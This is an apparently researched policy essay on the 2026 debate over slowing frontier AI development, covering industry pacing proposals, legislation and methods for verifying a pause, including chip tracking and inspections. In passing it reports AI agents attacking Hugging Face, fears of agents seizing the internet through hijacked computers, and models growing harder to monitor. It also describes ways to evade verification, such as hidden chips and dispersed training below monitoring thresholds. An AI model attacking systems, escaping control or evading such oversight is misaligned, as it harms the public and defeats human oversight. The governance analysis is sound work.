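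Preventing a breakdown could require a lot of power. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* uses nuclear war as an example. To eliminate that risk, the world might need a global government or a single country with a nuclear monopoly. But creating either would be the kind of momentous choice that people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. And an authority that ruled for 10,000 years to protect the debate would have ample time to achieve lock-in escape velocity.

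Several powers could instead agree to restrain one another, which would avoid a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries might program their military and police systems to uphold a treaty, and notes that the treaty needn't last indefinitely. But each side would have to be able to check the other's AI systems, which requires the same advances in reading weights as an everlasting constitution does. People who learned to build a reliable guardian for the reflection would also know how to end it permanently in their own favour.

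A delay limited to the steps that seem most likely to be final would need less enforcement than a general halt to progress, because fewer people would have reason to break it. Countries could ban claims to other star systems, for example, or ban giving an AI system command of an army with orders that nobody can amend. People could still trade, do research and govern themselves as before. Such a ban wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment.

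### The cost of waiting

If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up only 0.001 per cent of that time. But any harm from the delay would fall on the people living during those years. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence accounts for the people who would die while waiting for it, and if reflection held back medicine, many more would die waiting. If it delayed only the settlement of other galaxies, it would do little harm to the people alive at the time.

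The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejected the proposal outright. Even its supporters have to explain how it would end. If each generation put off the decision, as Bostrom fears could happen with a pause, nobody would ever use the option that the delay was meant to preserve. That would also be a kind of lock-in, though a tolerable one if life was good in the meantime.

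AI might shorten the wait. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which millions of superintelligent systems think more than 100 times as fast as humans, and so could do 10,000 years of thinking in a century. They might quickly settle technical questions, such as which arrangements would be stable. But if the aim is for people to work out what they want and reach some agreement, people will have to do part of the thinking themselves rather than simply take the machines' conclusions on trust.

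### What we might want to make permanent

Keeping every choice open would also mean leaving later people free to bring back slavery. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless to someone who fears a future fascist takeover. The most promising candidates for permanence are the protections people need to change their minds safely, such as bans on slavery and torture, the freedom to criticise those in power, and limits on how long anyone can rule. Making these permanent would close some options but help keep many more open.

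Some constitutions already attempt this. Germany's, adopted in 1949, protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from any amendment. Germans could still replace the whole document if enough of them wanted to. An AGI that enforced such a clause could remove that option, so the drafters would have to get the wording right the first time. They would have to decide, for example, whether the protections covered animals or conscious machines. MacAskill also warns that an agreement on a few minimal norms could grow into much more extensive lock-in.

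He suggests that some of the US founders' liberal values might last for an extremely long time if the United States builds superintelligence first and creates AGI-enforced institutions based on those values. But the founders also wrote a clause that barred any amendment from interfering with the import of slaves before 1808. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, as soon as the Constitution allowed. If the clause had no end date and an AGI had enforced it, Congress could never have banned the trade.

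## The case for an option to slow AI development

The proposals to slow AI that companies, employees and legislators made in 2026 concerned the next few years. Campaigners had earlier asked developers to stop, and now many developers were asking for help in making that possible.

### From a pause to the ability to pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The signers asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused.

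The institute organised another statement in October 2025. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Unlike the pause, the ban had no time limit, but it would have let developers keep building less capable systems.

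In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argued that developing advanced AI safely depends on progress in safety research, the ability to judge risks, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he was expressing his own views.

In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. They didn't think this had happened yet or that it was inevitable. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but they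 didn't promise that the company would stop alone.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, but wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

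Nolan reported more than 1,200 signers a day later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists some of the most senior: Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

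Some signers published doubts alongside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design voluntary arrangements before the government stepped in. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people in the industry want to prepare, but they only weakly suggest support for any particular slowdown.

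### From an option to a speed limit

By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

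He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei still thinks the pause people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. This objection doesn't apply to preparing for a pause. If the preparations take years, 2023 would have been a good time to start them.

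Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who also supported Amodei, doubted that research would slow but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

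On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

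Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may extend. It also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A fixed waiting period slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait makes the cycle about 12 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75 per cent longer. If AI cut the work to 10 days, the 14-day wait would more than double the cycle, and the 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. The real delay would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

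On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The thresholds would also need other tests, because further training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

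### What policymakers want

On 3 September, the five lead sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They left the framework's terms to the companies.

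Companies may need a government's help even to agree voluntarily to slow down. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Some members of the US Congress want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for both a ban and an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests the Democratic majority in the new Congress may make a law on AI development more likely, but President Trump could veto it.

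In September, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration has taken smaller steps, though. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. Amodei also credits the White House with an accord that advocated steps like his evaluators, and with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents.

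The September essay drew a hostile reaction in China. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety.

The European Union already has part of an option to slow AI development. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. But this power covers only the European market, so a developer could keep training the model elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but can't block their release.

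The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk acting either too early or too late. An option to slow down may appeal to governments facing this dilemma, because preparing for a pause is less disruptive than pausing and lets them pause sooner if stronger evidence of danger emerges. The dilemma remains, because they still have to decide how much evidence would justify using the option.

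### Why build it before anyone needs it?

The argument for preparing early is that AI development may move faster than people's understanding of what they are building, and some of the resulting harm could be irreversible. No developer can slow the whole field alone, so slowing it would require arrangements among several companies and countries, and these take time to set up. If they wait until they are sure they need them, the arrangements may not be ready in time.

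Suppose the arrangements for slowing down cost 1 unit and take three years to build. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the world will need to slow down, and that doing so would then prevent a loss of 40 units. Building the arrangements now is worth 3 units on average (0.1 × 40 − 1).

A government that waits for a warning pays nothing if the danger never appears, but it benefits only if the warning comes at least three years before the danger does. If the probability of such an early warning is w, waiting is worth 3.9w (0.1 × w × 39). Building now is therefore better unless w is above about 77 per cent. If the arrangements took only a few months to build, warnings would more often come in time, and waiting would make more sense.

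The option's value also depends on whether anyone would use it. If governments and companies would slow down in a fraction u of the cases where they should, building the option now is worth 4u − 1, so it is a waste of money if u is below one quarter.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the public evidence that AI development may outpace understanding comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. In March, the company asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat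 lower.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the program had a lot of room for improvement, so these results are weak evidence of how much faster a company could train a frontier model.

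In another experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in safety research, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much the agents closed the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieved when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the results didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

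Models are still worse at judging what to try next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly. Another copy of Claude that could see how the work had turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

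The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. If AI did four fifths of the work ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the process would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI finished its share instantly, the process would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, three years of progress would take about a year and a half. This is a large effect, but much smaller than figures for single tasks might suggest, and far from the runaway acceleration some people fear.

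Faster AI progress will leave our understanding behind only if safety research doesn't speed up as much. The supervision experiment suggests that AI can help with safety research too. But OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and evaluators may need human judgement most when results are ambiguous. Nobody has shown whether AI speeds up safety research or capabilities research more, so the danger is plausible but not established.

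### Would it be too late to start later?

The claim that some AI harm would be irreversible is well supported for published model weights but more speculative for loss of control. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He estimates that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But people contained the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage. Favaro and Clark worry that small flaws in a model's aims could grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

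Favaro and Clark also point out that even a very capable AI couldn't discover the effects of taking a drug for decades without waiting decades, or hold elections before the constitution allows. These limits would give society time to react to some changes. They would protect much less against cyberattacks, which aren't subject to such delays.

How long the preparations would take depends on what governments want to do. Anthropic compares an international pause to Cold War arms treaties, for which it says countries spent decades building trust and inspection methods. A single government or company can act much faster. In June, the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models within five hours, with no special arrangements in place. METR's evaluators started work inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed the idea. Starting early is therefore more important for an agreement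 between countries than for measures that one government or company can take itself.

The third part of the argument, that no developer can slow the field alone, is also partly right. Favaro and Clark argue that a company that paused by itself would mainly change which company was ahead. Competition may also explain why Anthropic imposed a 14-day wait on itself while recommending at least 60 days for everyone. But Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between the two could considerably slow the most advanced work, at least until their rivals closed the gap.

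### Would countries keep to an agreement?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks countries would cheat. Each would expect military and commercial advantages from continuing while the others stopped, and nobody could force a country as powerful as China or the United States to comply. The group earlier tried to promote a neutral international organisation that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It found it easier to work out what such an organisation should do than to get rival countries to commit to it, and it expects the same problem with AI.

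Countries can become more willing to commit, though, if they can check whether others are complying. Suppose two countries each get 5 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A country that races while the other slows down gets 6, so it has a reason to cheat. But if the other country would detect this with probability d and immediately start racing too, cheating is worth 6 − 4d on average. Both countries then do better to keep the agreement if d is above one quarter. A country may also lose its reason to cheat if its leaders come to believe they couldn't control what they were racing to build.

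This reply works only if countries can respond before one that cheats gains a decisive lead. It also fails if leaders prefer everyone racing to everyone slowing down, as Trump's remark about winning suggests.

The group also fears that enforcement would require surveillance of computing worldwide, and that talk of dangerous AI encourages governments to treat it as a weapon. In the 1970s, the US government classified encryption as a weapon and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Inspectors could avoid much of the surveillance by watching only the largest data centres. The second fear is harder to answer, because warnings about AI's power could persuade a government to control it for its own use instead of slowing it down.

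Goldstein (2026) is more sympathetic. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he argues that Anthropic is right to raise the alarm but understates the obstacles. Countries have little time, training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and an agreement would have to cover chipmakers as well as AI developers. He also notes that Anthropic's June article never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause is impossible without it.

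Amodei partly addressed the last point in his September essay by making agreement with authoritarian governments his third step. Goldstein's point that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips also helps the case for an option, because it gives inspectors a place to start counting them. If the goal is worthwhile, its difficulty is a reason to start early. Goldstein himself prefers a collective effort against steep odds to doing nothing.

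### Do the companies mean it?

Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development shortly before it sold shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Warning that a product could soon rebuild itself also advertises its power. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it, Outlook Business reports. A company near the front might also benefit from rules that made it harder for others to catch up.

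These motives are a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's word, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. Employees of its competitors signed a similar request in July, and state legislators with no AI products to sell made their own in September. Anthropic also kept asking for rules after it sold its shares in November, though it still had investors to impress. Its proposals would restrict its own work too, and the delay to its next model probably has a commercial cost.

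Outsiders can more easily judge the companies' sincerity if they can check what the companies do. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that wants to evade them. In his view, Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows.

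In June, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, predicted that Anthropic would never use the option it was asking for, calling it "an option they don't actually plan to take". Amodei's later statements give this some support. In November, he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did too. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone.

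The two statements are compatible if Amodei opposes only a general halt and would accept a short pause or a slower pace. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back some work in 2026 without an agreement, so they are willing to use at least a weak form of the option. But this doesn't show whether they would stop for a year if the evidence warranted it. They would be more likely to do so if they had promised to stop on specific evidence than if they had only said they were willing to stop.

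### Why not stop now?

Some critics think the companies are asking for too little. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. In *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response to speeches at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) welcomes calls for pacing but considers practical solutions urgent. Hinton thinks Congress may have only about a year to act, and puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. If he is right, preparations that take several years could come too late.

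Asking for an option to slow down could also reduce the pressure to act, as the plan to keep buried nuclear waste retrievable may have done. Legislators might feel they had dealt with AI once they had funded research on how to pause it.

Amodei replies that authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no argument in the essay for the last claim, and the October 2025 statement called for a scientific consensus on that point. The worry about authoritarian countries applies mainly to a ban those countries don't join. The benefits are a reason to keep a ban narrow, since many of them may not require superintelligence.

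A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need much of the same preparation as an option to pause. Countries would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence and find a way to check that nobody was building it. People who want a ban and people who want only the option can therefore support the same early work on verification. They could also support domestic rules in the meantime, since a government can restrict companies on its own territory without a treaty.

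Supporters of a ban and supporters of an option would still disagree about what should happen if nobody made a decision. A ban would stop development of superintelligence until supporters of development persuaded governments that it was safe, whereas an option alone would let it continue until opponents persuaded governments that it was dangerous. The ban is more attractive if the dangerous step might come without warning and couldn't be undone, and the option if warnings are likely to come early enough to act on.

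## What a usable option to slow down requires

Even an early warning is useful only if governments and companies have already worked out how they would respond. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who asked for an option to slow down, wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they left all three questions open. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that without exit criteria a pause is only a deferral, because nobody would know what safety research had to achieve before development could resume.

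### The parts of a pause

An order to "stop AI development" is too vague for anyone to obey or check. A workable pause needs a defined activity to stop, a trigger, someone to decide, a way to carry out the decision, a way to check compliance, and a condition for ending it.

A pause could apply to training models above a certain size, using a new model for AI research inside the company, or releasing it to the public. If it covers only releases, a company can still use its unreleased model to build the next one. Large training runs are the easiest to measure, because the amount of calculation depends on the number of chips and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in good conditions, so 10,000 of them can perform nearly 10²⁶ in 100 days.

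The trigger for slowing down could be a failed safety test, or evidence that AI systems are doing most of the work of designing their successors. A precise trigger leaves less to argue about, but companies may train their models to pass the test, and the test may miss a danger nobody foresaw. A broad trigger, such as "serious danger to the public", covers unforeseen dangers but gives more power to whoever interprets it.

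The rule for deciding when to pause can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose five evaluators judge a model independently, and each recognises a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, they will stop only 33 per cent of dangerous models. If any one of them can start a pause, they will stop almost every dangerous model but also 41 per cent of safe ones. A majority vote would stop 94 per cent of dangerous models and fewer than 1 per cent of safe ones. Real evaluators would do less well, because they would share some blind spots.

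A pause in training is fairly simple to carry out. Developers regularly save copies of a model during a run, so they can stop and later resume from the latest copy. Meanwhile, they can use the chips to serve customers with older models. This makes a pause cheaper but also makes cheating harder to spot, since the data centre is busy either way.

### Counting and locating the chips

Favaro and Clark distinguish detecting violations from verifying compliance, which is a higher standard. A country might have a good chance of noticing a rival's secret project and still be unable to satisfy itself that the rival has none.

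Verification usually starts with chips because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, and because few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out these reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

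Inspectors would compare the chipmakers' production and sales records with what owners declared. Suppose factories have shipped a million chips and owners declare 960,000. The other 40,000 might be broken, but if somebody has hidden them in a working data centre, they could repeat the training of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open models from 2025, in about a day and a half.

Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones, which inspectors can follow from the factory. Goldstein estimates that total computing capacity is growing by more than 300 per cent a year, so today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would search for missing chips using mandatory reports, electricity records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

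A chip can also help show where it is. If it answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make it seem closer. In late 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software for locating its chips this way. An owner who wanted to hide a chip could leave the software off or disconnect the chip.

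### Finding the large training runs

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, and the largest sites draw far more. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power they supply. But a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

Training is easier to distinguish from serving customers inside the data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer alone. Inspectors could therefore tell the two apart by monitoring traffic between groups of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, also considers chips that can exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of neighbours. These chips could still serve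 customers, but large-scale training would be impractical.

### Inspecting the data centres

Inspectors can check whether a company has accounted for all its computing time. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the company's records cover only 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 are enough for about 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b. The chips might have been idle during those hours, so inspectors would need readings from the machines as well as the company's records.

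Inspectors would also have to check that the recorded work was genuine. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run, along with a record of the data and settings. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen segments and see whether they got the same weights. If a company had falsified 50 of 1,000 segments, repeating 60 would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Repeating a segment exactly is difficult, though, because small differences in how chips round numbers can change the result.

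Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could report how their owners were using them, so fewer inspectors would have to visit. The researchers say these remote checks are at an early stage.

### Keeping secrets

Companies don't want inspectors to see their weights, training methods or customers' data, and armed forces have even more to keep secret. One solution is to check the records on a computer that never leaves the building. The company first hands over a short digital fingerprint of its records, so that it can't change them later without being caught. The computer then compares the records with the fingerprint, repeats a few segments of training, and reports only whether the checks passed.

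Both sides would have to trust that computer. The company would fear that the computer was secretly transmitting data, and the inspectors would fear that the company had altered it to report a pass. Both sides could examine the design and randomly choose which of several identical machines to use, but no two governments have yet relied on such a device for AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, concludes that countries could eventually combine six largely independent methods to check compliance. These include security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A country trying to cheat would then have to defeat several methods at once. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the devices.

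| Step | What exists | What is still in development | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales, customs and export records | A register covering every country | A stock hidden before the count |
| Locating chips | Site visits and optional software | Location checks that owners can't turn off | Chips kept offline |
| Finding training runs | Satellite images and electricity records | Devices that distinguish training from other work | Training spread over many small sites |
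| Inspecting data centres | Interviews and visits by invitation | Exact repetition of training segments; tamper-resistant chips | Methods that need much less computing |
| Protecting secrets | Limited-access rules from arms control | A checking computer that both sides trust | A hidden flaw in the computer |

### The missile treaty

Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technology. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, six years after negotiations began. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

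The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the sites to verify the numbers. By mid-1991, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, including 1,846 Soviet ones. Inspectors could also visit at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first, to check that no banned missiles had returned.

Each country kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. At Votkinsk in Russia, the Americans were looking for the banned SS-20, whose first stage looked much like that of a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. X-raying part of the cargo let them tell the two apart without seeing the whole design. The checking computer for AI is meant to do something similar.

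The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The two countries could discuss the matter in a joint commission, but nobody had the authority to rule on it. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Trump had also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, was free to build the banned missiles.

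The INF Treaty was easier to verify than a limit on AI would be. Because it banned the missiles completely, inspectors who found even one had proof of a violation. AI chips would remain legal, so inspectors would have to know what thousands of them were doing. Withdrawal from an AI limit would also be more dangerous. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, which gave governments some time to respond to a country that wanted to build missiles again, but a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

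### A worked design from MIRI

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that specifies most parts of a pause. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could change the thresholds. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement has to cover every country.

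It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller runs without either. The ban would start well below the frontier, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for its R1 model and OpenAI about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

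Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single chip would be too many. In a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²², few enough to need no approval. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

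The agreement would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and on anything that would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

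Dispersed computing is a more immediate problem. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips in groups of eight across three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, so it would have needed approval under the agreement, even though each group was half the size that requires monitoring. Eight hidden groups of 15 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations, where the ban starts, in about 100 days if slow connections between them didn't delay the run. Each group would fall below the 16-chip threshold for monitoring, though a chip register and whistleblowers might still expose them.

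If inspectors caught a violation, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and countries could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. The coalition would lift the restrictions when the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first.

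### Objections to the MIRI design

Scher and colleagues concede that there isn't enough political will for their proposed agreement, that the United States would give up its lead under it, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding stricter ones as governments become more worried. This makes the plan more realistic, but the early stages wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

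Critics of a pause worry that governments could abuse the powers they would need to monitor chips and researchers. Researchers who propose a pause reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They would keep the authorities' powers narrow and have several countries share control. This reply is strongest for people who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone who doubts that it is coming would be accepting the surveillance for little benefit.

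The research ban may be the weakest part. An idea for a better algorithm is harder to track than a chip with a serial number, because it can fit in a notebook, and a researcher working on permitted specialised systems may discover it by accident. A country could also hide a small team more easily than a data centre. Scher and colleagues would prefer not to restrict research, but they see no other way to keep the computing limits effective for long.

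Another objection is that a short pause might be enough, because AI systems could soon do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to rely on. Anthropic's experiment with AI agents doing safety research gives the objection limited support.

The design also assumes that governments act before developers have trained dangerous systems. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training aren't enough, because people can use the existing model to find more efficient methods. Controlling how people use models would require more intrusive inspections. AI was already speeding up the development of Anthropic's models in 2026, so this assumption is less secure than when Scher and colleagues wrote the proposal.

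Finally, the exit conditions leave room for dispute. "An established consensus" could mean agreement among most researchers or nearly all of them, and a country that was behind might keep saying the evidence was too weak. The council could reduce this problem by choosing the tests and the judges before the pause began.

### A looser agreement among companies

The pacing framework that Bores and colleagues asked the companies to negotiate would be much looser. The legislators' only test for ending it was whether progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for more capable systems.

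| | INF Treaty | MIRI's proposal | Company framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Ground-launched missiles of certain ranges | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | The pace of frontier development, in a way the companies would define |
| When does it start? | When the treaty takes effect | When the agreement takes effect | When the companies agree |
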